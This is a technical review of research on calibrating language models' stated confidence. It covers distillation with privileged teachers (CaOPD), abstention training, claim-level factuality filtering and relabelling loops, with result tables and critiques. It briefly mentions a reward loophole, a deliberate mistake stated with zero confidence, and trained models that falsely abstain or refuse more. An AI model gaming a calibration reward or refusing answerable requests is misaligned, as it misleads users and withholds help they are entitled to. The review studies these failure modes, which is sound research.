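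which holds only if the contexts have not been selected for being helpful. Suppose Model A, with its success rate of 0.7 on the dwarf question, sometimes gets a good note and equally often a poor one. It is right 90% of the time with a good note and 50% with a poor one. Someone who can't see the note should predict 70%, as the first proposition has it. If the developer uses only good notes, the teacher is right 90% of the time, and 90% becomes the best prediction. A student that learns this figure will be overconfident by 20 points when it answers without notes.

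SDFT and SDPO are examples of the second situation, because their contexts are correct responses. If the teacher always has a correct solution and always states 1.0, the target is wrong but easy to learn, because the student can match it perfectly by always stating 1.0. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, describe the teacher's confidence as a "ghost" target that the student can never recover from the question.

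The second proposition explains less about stated confidence, because a teacher can be almost certain of its next token even when that token is part of a stated confidence of "0.3". The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose depends on making the teacher sure of a modest number.

A teacher that sees the solution can still be a good judge. If the student has just written "Thorin", a teacher with the correct answer, "Gimli", in its prompt could compare the two names and give a low confidence. It would then be grading the student's answer, much as reinforcement learning does. The harm comes when the teacher instead states the confidence that would suit its own answer after seeing the solution.

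### Putting the student's success rate back

Zhang and colleagues' method, Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's help with the answer and replaces the confidence:

1. The current student answers the question K times without the privileged context, and a grader marks the answers. The share of right answers is the estimate μ̂(x).
2. The student writes one more response, and a program overwrites its stated confidence with μ̂(x).
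3. The program also overwrites the confidence in the teacher's context with μ̂(x).
4. Student and teacher both compute token probabilities along the revised response, and the update reduces the reverse KL at every token.

If the model gets the dwarf question right in six of eight attempts, both texts give a confidence of 0.75. The third step is essential because the teacher's probabilities at the confidence line depend on the text before it. If the teacher's example still ended in "1.0", the teacher would keep pushing the student towards "1.0". The overwritten number in the response can't affect how the teacher scores the reasoning, because the reasoning comes first.

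The rollouts come from a periodically updated copy of the student, so the targets closely follow the student's progress. They require almost no extra computation in SDPO, which already samples and grades several responses per question, but SDFT has to generate K more.

A grader isn't necessary. Zhang and colleagues also had the privileged teacher write a reference answer and counted how many of the student's answers agreed with it. If the student gives the same wrong answer eight times and the teacher gives the right one, the target is 0, whereas it would have been 1 if based on agreement among the student's own answers. With Qwen3-8B, using the teacher's answer was only slightly worse than using a grader, with ECE rising from 0.266 to 0.271 on science questions and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use.

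### Did the confidence gap close?

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tool use, where the model has to choose the right function call for a request. Their overconfidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy. The table gives it in percentage points:

| Model and test | Before | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
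| Qwen, science | +58.7 | +48.1 | −11.8 | +12.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen, tool use | +32.4 | +32.0 | −0.7 | +31.1 | −5.7 |
| Olmo, science | +49.3 | +43.0 | +8.1 | +31.9 | +22.7 |
| Olmo, tool use | +36.7 | +30.5 | +17.0 | +30.5 | +11.0 |

In the paper's table, ordinary distillation narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight comparisons with the original model, contrary to the paper's text, which has the gap widening. Average confidence rose every time, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more. On science questions, SDFT raised Qwen's confidence from 0.897 to 0.972 and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%. Most of the overconfidence was there before distillation, which failed to remove it.

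CaOPD narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy every time. On science questions with SDFT, it overcorrected and left Qwen underconfident, with an average confidence of 38% and an accuracy of 50%. Olmo remained clearly overconfident in most cases.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in such an average, and the other measures show how much of this happened. The last column is the Brier score a model would get by always stating its overall accuracy, calculated from the reported accuracies:

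| Method, model and test | ECE without CaOPD | ECE with CaOPD | Brier with CaOPD | Brier of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT, Qwen, science | 0.486 | 0.266 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
| SDFT, Qwen, tool use | 0.321 | 0.228 | 0.242 | 0.208 |
| SDFT, Olmo, science | 0.429 | 0.176 | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| SDFT, Olmo, tool use | 0.304 | 0.177 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| SDPO, Qwen, science | 0.157 | 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.158 |
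| SDPO, Qwen, tool use | 0.298 | 0.133 | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| SDPO, Olmo, science | 0.286 | 0.241 | 0.210 | 0.230 |
| SDPO, Olmo, tool use | 0.314 | 0.180 | 0.197 | 0.219 |

For Qwen on tool use with SDFT, the gap is only −0.7 points, but the ECE is 0.228, so the typical error is still more than 20 points. In three of the four SDFT rows, a constant guess would have had a better Brier score than the trained model. With SDPO, CaOPD beats the constant guess every time.

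Some of the remaining error may be noise. The tool-use accuracies in the SDFT experiments are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests that the test had 68 questions. Qwen's improvement from 67.6% to 70.6% with CaOPD would then be only two more correct answers. ECE also tends to come out too high when each bin holds only a few answers.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the science questions to twelve leading models of early 2026 and concluded that greater capability does not eliminate overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average stated confidence was 99.7%, but its accuracy was only 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6's average confidence matched its accuracy at 83.8%, however, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. The models' developers have not disclosed enough about the training for us to tell whether privileged teachers contributed to any of these results.

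### Is it better than rewarding calibration?

Zhang and colleagues argue that RLCR, which puts the squared error of the confidence into the reward, pays for calibration with accuracy. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, where GRPO is trained only on correctness:

| Method | Accuracy, science | ECE, science | Accuracy, tool use | ECE, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.5% | 0.169 | 65.7% | 0.304 |
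| RLCR | 65.8% | 0.143 | 61.9% | 0.175 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 0.157 | 66.2% | 0.298 |
| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | 0.141 | 70.9% | 0.133 |

On science questions, CaOPD and RLCR have practically the same ECE, but CaOPD is 14.5 points more accurate. About six of those points come from the gap between their baselines, SDPO and GRPO, and have nothing to do with confidence. Comparing each method with its own baseline shows how calibration affects accuracy. RLCR lost 8.7 points against GRPO, and CaOPD lost 0.3 against SDPO. On tool use, RLCR lost 3.8 points and CaOPD gained 4.7.

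That favours CaOPD, but RLCR's loss on science questions was much larger than in the earlier experiments on HotpotQA and mathematics, so its size seems to depend on the task and settings. With Olmo on science questions, RLCR had a lower ECE than CaOPD (0.229 against 0.241) but a worse Brier score.

### Other subjects and further training

If CaOPD teaches a model to judge its own chances, the skill should carry over to tasks outside its training. Zhang and colleagues trained on one domain with SDFT and tested on the other:

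| Model, training and test | Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tool use to science | SDFT | 36.7% | 0.961 | 0.599 |
| | CaOPD | 44.3% | 0.334 | 0.358 |
| Qwen, science to tool use | SDFT | 66.2% | 0.991 | 0.329 |
| | CaOPD | 64.7% | 0.954 | 0.307 |
| Olmo, tool use to science | SDFT | 32.9% | 0.903 | 0.574 |
| | CaOPD | 38.1% | 0.752 | 0.371 |
| Olmo, science to tool use | SDFT | 50.0% | 0.872 | 0.381 |
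| | CaOPD | 54.4% | 0.864 | 0.320 |

The researchers discuss only the first pair in the main text, and conclude from it that the model has learned a general skill. In the other direction, Qwen's confidence on tool use was 0.954, close to the 0.971 it had before any training. Even in the first pair, where training on tool use with CaOPD lowered Qwen's confidence on science questions, CaOPD was no better than SDFT at ranking answers. The chance that a right answer got strictly higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.348 with CaOPD and 0.353 with SDFT.

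The researchers also trained models on the two domains in sequence. After tool use and then science, Qwen had an ECE of 0.126 on science with CaOPD, compared with 0.513 with SDFT. The researchers say CaOPD prevents "calibration forgetting", but both sequential experiments test the model on the domain it trained on last, so they don't measure whether it forgot anything about the first. CaOPD also had a worse Brier score than SDFT (0.331 against 0.294) when Olmo trained on science and then tool use. Olmo's average confidence with CaOPD was 0.427, while its accuracy was 67.6%.

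### How many rollouts, and for which answer?

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of rollouts, K, from 1 to 32. Accuracy hardly changed, but with four rollouts or fewer the model stayed overconfident. They settled on eight, which allows nine different targets. At a success rate of 0.5, a target from eight rollouts still has a standard error of about 0.18.

With a single rollout, every target is 0 or 1. Averaging over updates corrects this less well than it would for a numerical output, because the model writes its confidence as text. Suppose the success rate is 0.7, and the teacher puts 99% probability on "1.0" in 70% of updates and on "0.0" in the rest. The student that minimises the average reverse KL writes "1.0" 86% of the time, and always does at temperature 0. This may be why Qwen was overconfident on tasks it mostly got right when it was trained with few rollouts.

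Whatever the value of K, every answer to a question gets the same target, whether it is "Thorin" or "Gimli", so the method can teach a model which questions are hard for it, but not which of its answers to one question are wrong. In one tool-use test example, a user asks for the text of Proverbs 18:24. The model trained with SDFT adds two parameters that the correct call leaves out and states a confidence of 1.00. The CaOPD model makes the same kind of mistake but states 0.10, which is a useful warning. But if 0.10 is its success rate on that question, the training target would also be 0.10 when it makes the call correctly. DCPO avoids this by blending the question's success rate with the answer's own mark.

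A model's confidence can also be too low without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a small CaOPD model answer easy questions and send the ones it is unsure about to a larger model. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model was right about 58% of the time, with an average confidence of roughly 0.3. They describe this confidence as faithfully reflecting the model's limits, but it is about 28 points too low. A system built on this model would send the larger model many questions that the small one could have answered.

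### Can a better teacher supply the confidence?

A student can learn miscalibrated confidence even from a teacher that has no privileged context. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared students trained on the same model's responses with different confidence labels. In one group of answers, only 14% were right, but the original model stated an average confidence of 0.675. A student trained on those stated values gave 0.756. Another student was trained on labels from a classifier that read the model's hidden states. The classifier gave 0.191, and the student stated 0.295. Each student's confidence followed its labels, so hiding the solution from the teacher does not by itself make the labels accurate.

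*Only Say What You Know* (2026) takes the opposite approach and has a stronger model correct a smaller one's reliability estimates as the smaller one writes. Like the fixed expert in DAgger, the stronger model can judge a particular answer, but it is less reliable at judging how hard a question is for the student. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how, in tasks with many steps, a student agent's mistakes take it into situations the teacher seldom meets, where a reliability estimate fitted to the teacher is too optimistic. Few studies have tested whether calibration survives distillation into smaller agents.

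### Doubt inside the reasoning

CaOPD corrects the number at the end and leaves the reasoning to the teacher with the solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that such a teacher removes doubt from the reasoning as well. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems and counted ten words that often express uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check":

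| What the model sees besides the problem | Right | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Most of the drop comes from shorter responses, but the words also became rarer, falling from 14 per thousand tokens to 5. The teacher doesn't need to search for the solution, so its responses express little of the doubt that goes with searching. Copying this style makes the student less accurate, because it does have to search. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on the same number of correct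 responses written without the solution left it at 51.0%.

On-policy training did not prevent the loss of accuracy. SDPO with a teacher that saw the full solution cut the AIME score by about 40%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly. To test whether the absence of the ten words caused the drop, the team penalised them during reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell again, though by less. This is evidence of a causal effect, but penalising "wait" and "check" may suppress the checking itself as well as the expression of doubt.

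In chemistry, by contrast, SDPO made responses shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the chemistry collection's lack of variety, since it has only six main types of problem, which appear in both training and testing. CaOPD's science questions come from the same collection, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it on mathematics, so the good accuracy they report may not carry over to more varied tasks. Kim and colleagues also found that the loss grew when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, because each became more confident in response to the other. CaOPD's settings include a teacher that follows the student at the same rate.

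These shifts may not come from the information in the solution. He and colleagues measured how extra text in a teacher's prompt changed the teacher's probabilities along the same student responses, covering about 60 million tokens. With a correct solution in the prompt, the log-probabilities of "maybe" and "however" each moved by more than 0.01 in 97% of the places where the word occurred, compared with under 10% for most digits. When the researchers replaced the right final answer with a wrong one, 89% of the tokens affected by both answers still moved in the same direction. A large part of the teacher's signal therefore comes from having an answer in the prompt, whether or not that answer is correct.

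The proposed remedy, Cal-OPD, runs the teacher with a helpful context and a misleading one, and records the range of probabilities it gives each token. The student learns only from the part of the teacher-student difference that falls outside this range. This kept 52% to 65% of the original signal and gave better results in mathematics than ordinary on-policy distillation. It should also change fewer of the student's hedging words, because the teacher's probabilities vary most on those words.

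Li, Xue and colleagues found little benefit from giving the teacher the solution. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with teacher and student both in reasoning mode. Average accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7%, and responses became 18% longer, whereas they became shorter in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different losses and training lengths, which may explain why their results differ. Accuracy rose to 56.2% when the student practised without reasoning mode and the teacher and the final test used it. But it reached 55.4% even when the teacher had no solution, so most of that gain came from the reasoning mode. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result by Ding and Zhang, who matched one method's gains without using the teacher's scores, by applying a fixed penalty to the least likely fifth of the student's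 tokens.

### A teacher that only has permission

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu give the teacher extra instructions but no extra facts. In their payphone experiment, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student, and its prompt has only two sentences that the student's lacks, telling it to answer if the given information is sufficient and to abstain if it isn't. Because these sentences are the same for every question, the teacher's behaviour depends only on its weights and on text that the student also has. The student can therefore learn to match it exactly, which is impossible when the teacher's behaviour depends on a hidden solution.

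Each of the ten updates used 32 rollouts, and nobody supplied an answer or told the model that the problem was unanswerable. The test has 340 answerable questions and 404 that lack a premise. False abstention is the share of answerable questions that the model declined:

| Model | Method | Correct overall | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, abstained | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
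| 1.7B | Untrained | 67.7% | 84.7% | 53.5% | 0.3% |
| | Extra sentences in the prompt | 75.5% | 82.6% | 69.6% | 0.6% |
| | Ten updates | 73.1% | 83.8% | 64.1% | 0.3% |
| 4B | Untrained | 66.9% | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| | Extra sentences in the prompt | 81.9% | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| | Ten updates | 86.6% | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| 8B | Untrained | 68.0% | 92.1% | 47.8% | 0.0% |
| | Extra sentences in the prompt | 83.9% | 90.0% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
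| | Ten updates | 87.4% | 89.1% | 85.9% | 2.6% |

Prompting the 4B model without training it produces 15 of the 20 points gained. The trained student abstains more often than its teacher on both kinds of question, and nearly all of its lost accuracy on answerable questions comes from false abstention.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how many questions lack a premise. Such questions make up 54% of this test, probably far more than in ordinary use. At the rates in the table, training the 4B model improves its overall score only if more than about 8% of questions lack a premise, and training beats the prompt only if more than about 22% do.

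More data did not help. One pass through 1,120 mixed problems gave the 4B model 82.8%, and one pass through 672 unanswerable problems gave 86.0%. Teacher and student already agree on solvable problems, so those add little to the update. When training on a single problem, the choice of problem matters. Li and Gu trained on six others and found that accuracy rose with the initial disagreement between teacher and student, from about 67% for the two problems with the least to 83% for the two with the most. But the payphone problem ranked only 541st of 599 by this measure and still beat all six, so the measure is better at ruling out useless problems than at finding the best one.

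The smallest model peaked at 80.4% after four updates and fell to 73.1% after ten. Li and Gu attribute the decline to growing caution, but that doesn't fit their final figures, which show false abstention no higher than before training. If accuracy on answerable questions stayed near 85%, abstention on the others must have dropped from about 77% to 64%. The model seems to have lost some of the behaviour it had just learned. Either way, a fixed number of updates is risky, because a developer without labels wouldn't know when the model had peaked.

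Training mainly changed how often the 4B model answered a question after identifying a gap in it. The model's reasoning identified the gap in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions before training and 356 afterwards, but the number of those it answered anyway fell from 135 to 16. A classifier trained on the original model's hidden states distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training.

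The test doesn't cover missing knowledge, which is a harder case. If a model half remembers the title of the Han Solo film, the question is still complete, so the teacher's two-sentence instruction gives it no clear reason to abstain. A different instruction could permit "I don't know", but the student would then learn the model's own judgment of its memory, with no grader to correct it. Li and Gu acknowledge that the method provides no training signal when neither the prompted teacher nor its hidden states show any doubt. They also found that longer training raised false abstention on graduate-level science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge can look like missing information in the question.

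## How are targets set for long answers with many claims?

A question about the title of the Han Solo film has one answer, so one target is enough. A request for a paragraph about the film is different. The model may know the year of release, half remember the director and have no idea who wrote the music. A single "I don't know" or "about 60%" would then misdescribe most of what it writes. Researchers therefore set targets for individual claims:

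1. Split the text into claims that can be checked one at a time. A language model usually does this.
2. Estimate how well the model knows each claim, from repeated samples or from its hidden states.
3. Keep the well-supported claims, hedge the doubtful ones and drop the rest. Another language model can join what remains into fluent text.

Suppose a developer samples ten paragraphs about the film and grades what they contain on four points. We treat the fractions as true success rates. The rule is to state a claim plainly at 0.75 or above, drop it below 0.25 and hedge it in between:

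| Claim | Success rate | Target |
|---|---|---|
| It is a Star Wars film | 1.0 | State it |
| It came out in 2018 | 0.8 | State it |
| Ron Howard directed it | 0.5 | "Ron Howard may have directed it" |
| John Powell wrote the score | 0.1 | Leave it out |

A model that answers all four points without hedging gets 2.4 right and 1.6 wrong on average. Refusing the request gives up all 2.4 correct points. If the model follows the claim-level targets, it gets 2.3 right and 0.7 wrong, and most of those errors are hedged. If errors are independent, all four points are right only 4% of the time, so a rule that required the whole paragraph to be right would nearly always lead to a refusal.

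A developer without a grader can count how many sampled answers agree on a claim, but this won't catch mistakes the model makes consistently.

### Better facts or familiar ones?

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, ran the experiment on retrieved documents that Gekhman and colleagues cite. Llama 2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people, either from memory or with documents. The researchers trained copies of the model on the results and tested them on 183 people. FActScore is the percentage of a text's claims that a checker finds supported:

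| Training | FActScore | Right claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with documents during the test | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on text from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on text written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preferring the more factual of its own texts | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preferring text written with documents to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

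The two fine-tuned models differ only slightly, but the two preference-trained models differ a lot. The last model made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 36 for the model above it. It seems to have learned to write as if it had documents to consult, without gaining any more knowledge.

The full FLAME method first has the model identify which instructions call for facts. For those instructions, it replaces human-written answers with the model's own and adds preference pairs ranked by factuality. With Llama 2 70B, the FActScore on biographies was 47.9, compared with 42.3 after ordinary training, and the model followed instructions about equally well. The targets were still whole responses, so training on a preferred biography reinforced its wrong claims along with its right ones.

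### Filtering claims by what the model believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) applied the same idea to single claims. The researchers used three open models with about 7 billion parameters and three subjects: people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms. The training text came either from Wikipedia or from ten responses by the model itself. They split the responses into claims and compared two filters:

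- The document filter kept a claim if a checking model, MiniCheck, found support for it in the Wikipedia article.
- The probe filter kept a claim if a classifier reading the model's hidden states predicted that it was supported.

A language model then merged the surviving claims into a new text. If none survived, the target was a refusal. Every version kept the same number of claims per training example, so differences in length could not explain the results. The table shows the percentage of supported claims when the trained models wrote about new subjects:

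| Subject and model | Untrained | Wikipedia text | Own text, random claims | Own text, document filter | Own text, probe filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| People, Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| People, Llama 2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots, Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots, Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
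| Plots, Llama 2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical, Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical, Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical, Llama 2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

The probe filter beat the document filter in all nine rows, by 0.1 to 7.9 points, although the training data it produced were less factual. MiniCheck found support for only 64% to 86% of the claims the probe kept, while the claims the document filter kept were all supported by definition. The researchers call the combination in the last column Epistemic Training. It needs documents only to train the probe, which took 151 to 250 subjects.

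The paragraph about the Han Solo film suggests a reason for the result. Only one of the ten samples credits John Powell with the score, but a document filter keeps that claim because it is true. The training text then states a lucky guess as fact, which is the problem Schulman described. A probe that detects weak recall would drop the claim.

Some of the gain may have come about because the probe tended to keep short, vague claims, which are easier to get right. For a German geologist, it kept "Raumer published books", while the document filter kept the claim that he was a professor at the University of Halle. The researchers controlled the number of claims but not how specific they were. With medical terms, Mistral also refused 18% of requests after probe filtering and 3% after document filtering, though the refusal rate varied widely between runs. Calling what the probe detects "belief"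 is also an overstatement, because the probe was trained on MiniCheck's verdicts on other subjects.

All the models said much less after training. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10. Choosing claims at random raised Mistral's score from 29.6% to 53.4%, so a large part of the improvement over the untrained model did not depend on judging what the model knew.

Transfer to other subjects was uneven. After Epistemic Training on plots, 69% of Mistral's claims about people were supported, but it refused 45% of the requests. Llama 2 trained on medical terms scored 46.4% on plots, slightly below its score before training.

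### Marking doubt in the reasoning

Epistemic Training removes doubtful claims before the model sees them, so the model never practises recognising its own doubtful claims. The method in *Only Say What You Know* has the model mark doubt in its reasoning and then act on it:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. A program splits each reasoning step into claims and checks them against web search results.
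3. A step gets the label "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps.
5. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

The researchers trained on 5,000 questions and tested on five sets of factual prompts. Precision is the share of claims with support. Coverage compares the number of supported claims with the number expected for that kind of question, and the combined score is calculated from the two for each answer:

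| Model | Method | Precision | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| | Abstaining on whole answers | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| | Labelled reasoning | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 62.7 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| | Abstaining on whole answers | 47.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 |
| | Labelled reasoning | 72.5 | 78.8 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
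| | Abstaining on whole answers | 26.7 | 25.4 | 24.2 |
| | Labelled reasoning | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

The abstention rows look worse than they should because a refusal contains no supported claims and scores zero. Coverage also stops rising once an answer reaches the expected number of supported claims, so a shorter answer can score as well as a longer one. The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, and some of the lost text may have been correct detail whose removal didn't lower coverage.

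The model uses its labels. Its answers grew longer when the researchers randomly switched "unreliable" labels to "reliable", and shorter when they did the reverse.

However, each label comes from a single sampled line of reasoning and is not a success rate, so a lucky guess counts as reliable. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best, but they don't mean the model was 40% or 50% sure. A step with one claim scores either 0 or 1, so it gets the same label at any threshold between them. The threshold mainly determines how many errors a longer step may contain.

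### Judging a hedge by its reader

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) keep doubtful claims in the answer and attach a confidence to them. They call a text linguistically calibrated for a reader if the reader's forecasts based on it are calibrated.

Training has two stages. First, the original model writes many paragraphs on a topic, and a stronger model summarises them, turning the frequency of each claim into a stated confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% name another, the summary gives them confidences of roughly 90% and 5%. The original model then trains on these summaries, so its targets are stored labels based on agreement among its own paragraphs.

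The second stage is reinforcement learning. The current model writes a paragraph z, and a simulated reader uses it to answer a related question x. The reward is

log f(x, z)_y

where f(x, z)_y is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer y. A reader who gives it 60% earns the model −0.51, and one who gives it 30% earns −1.20. If the reader takes the stated probabilities at face value, the model does best on average by stating the true ones. Because the reward depends on the probability of the correct answer, a deliberate mistake with zero confidence gains nothing, unlike in the loophole that Damani and colleagues describe. The reward also follows the model as it changes, since each paragraph is new.

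Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on questions from TriviaQA. Both human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts from its paragraphs than from those of a model trained only for correctness, with equal or better accuracy. The advantage extended to science questions and biographies, which were not in the training data. This is encouraging because the reward tests each paragraph on only one question and leaves its other claims unchecked. The researchers attribute part of the gain on biographies to less precise claims, which also explain some of the accuracy of Epistemic Training.

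### A number for every claim

Later methods attach a numerical confidence to each claim. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) have the model list its claims with a confidence for each, and software can drop claims below a chosen threshold. When they rewarded correctness and calibration together, about 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. They give two reasons. First, most claims became correct as training progressed, which favoured high confidence for all claims. Second, responses to the same prompt contained different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflected which claims were right, and only weakly how well calibrated the confidences were.

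The remedy is to train the model on pairs of responses that make the same claims with different confidences, so that it prefers the response with the corrected confidences. A later stage rewards correct claims without updating the confidence tokens. The confidences could become outdated as accuracy improves, but in that stage accuracy on the FactBench test rose only from 82.5% to 84.4%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.159 to 0.136.

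On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% for the original model to 65.9%, but the ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. The final Brier score was 0.268, compared with about 0.225 for giving every claim a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. On FactBench, the Brier score was 0.195, compared with 0.132 for the same constant baseline. The model's confidences help to rank claims, but they are worse than the baseline as probabilities.

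In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and compared targets computed during training with targets stored beforehand. On biographies by Llama 3 8B, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.101 with on-policy reinforcement learning, which used fresh targets, and 0.092 with preference training on stored labels. Plain fine-tuning on the correct scores gave 0.166. With preference training, stored labels therefore did as well as fresh ones, but GPT-4o made the stored labels, while a copy of the 8B model graded the on-policy answers. Training also left the factual accuracy of the text roughly unchanged, so the stored labels had little chance to go out of date.

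### When one claim depends on another

A claim's success rate depends on the text before it. Suppose Ron Howard directed a film, but the model names him as the director only half the time and George Lucas the other half. The model then mentions one of the director's earlier films. After "Ron Howard", it names a correct one 90% of the time. After "George Lucas", it names a Lucas film, which is wrong. The average success rate is 0.45, but a target of 0.45 is 45 points too low after "Ron Howard" and 45 points too high after "George Lucas".

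Splitting the text can hide this error. "George Lucas directed *American Graffiti*" is true, so a checker given only that sentence will mark it as supported. Dropping claims can also make the remaining text incoherent. If the target leaves out the director's name, a later sentence about "his" earlier films loses its meaning, and the model may have to continue from text it would rarely have written.

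The probe in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* reads the prompt and one claim, but not the sentences between them. The researchers found that accuracy changed with a claim's position, in a direction that depended on the subject. In *LoVeC*, the model sees the earlier sentences and their scores when it scores the next one. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier scores did not affect later ones, but this doesn't show whether the model adjusts for an earlier factual mistake.

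A more exact target would require sampling several continuations from the same point in the text. With ten claims per biography and eight continuations per claim, the developer would have to generate 80 partial answers for each biography, and do so again as the model changed. Checking each claim once, or averaging over separate paragraphs, is less exact but takes much less work.

### What does "probably" mean?

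A target in words also needs a scale that assigns each word a probability. Suppose a claim has a success rate of 0.7, and one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% while another takes it to mean 85%. The word is then 10 points too low for the first reader and 15 points too high for the second. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites findings by Ulmer and colleagues that models seldom hedge, and by Eikema and colleagues that models' hedging vocabulary is inconsistent.

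One solution is to publish a scale, for example "probably" for success rates from 0.6 to 0.8. The developer can then tell when a hedge is out of date, because a claim whose success rate rises from 0.7 to 0.9 no longer fits "probably". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a more flexible scale, which gives each phrase a spread of perceived confidence based on ratings by several language models. These ratings may differ from how people read the phrases. Band and colleagues scored biographies using probabilities from a 1990 study of human readers, and had a language model extend them to other phrases.

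Zhang and colleagues prefer numbers because software can read them and apply a threshold. Numbers also avoid the problem of vocabulary, but a paragraph full of percentages is tiring to read. Training against a simulated reader lets the model choose its own wording, but the model and simulated reader could end up with a meaning for "probably" that people don't share. Band and colleagues limited this risk by penalising large departures from the model's earlier wording, and their results with human readers closely matched those with simulated readers.

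## How can relabelling create false confidence or false ignorance, and how would one notice?

Relabelling keeps targets close to the current model, but the developer makes each new round of labels from the answers of a model trained on the previous round. A wrong label can therefore change the model until the label looks right. For example, if the model learns to abstain, a grader will count fewer right answers. If it learns to repeat a mistake, its answers will agree with each other more often.

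### When abstentions count as failures

Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time when it tries, and the developer labels a question known if at least 50% of the sampled responses are right. If the program counts "I don't know" as a failure, then

measured success = 0.6 · (1 − a)

where a is the share of responses that abstain. Once a exceeds one in six, the measured figure drops below 50%, the question gets the label "I don't know", and training on that label makes the model abstain more. In this table, a "known" label halves the abstention rate and an "unknown" label moves it halfway to 100%:

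| Round | Abstains, first case | Measured success | Abstains, second case | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% | 20% | 48% |
| 2 | 5% | 57% | 60% | 24% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 58.5% | 80% | 12% |
| 4 | 1% | 59% | 90% | 6% |

The model's knowledge is the same in both cases and in every round. For a threshold τ and a true success rate μ, the loop starts when the abstention rate a exceeds 1 − τ/μ. With τ = 0.5, that limit is 44% for a question the model answers correctly nine times in ten, but only 9% at a success rate of 0.55, so questions just above the threshold are the most easily caught in the loop. Sampling noise can also start it. Even if the model never abstains, ten samples at a success rate of 0.6 contain fewer than five right answers 17% of the time. One such unlucky label can push the abstention rate past one in six, the limit at that success rate, and become permanent,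 whereas normally the next round would probably correct it.

Self-labelling only once mostly avoids this problem, because the developer samples the original model before it has learned to abstain. The risk starts with the second round, and the developer can address it by making the model answer whenever they measure what it knows. If the prompt doesn't allow abstaining, the measured rate stays at 0.6 however cautious the model has become.

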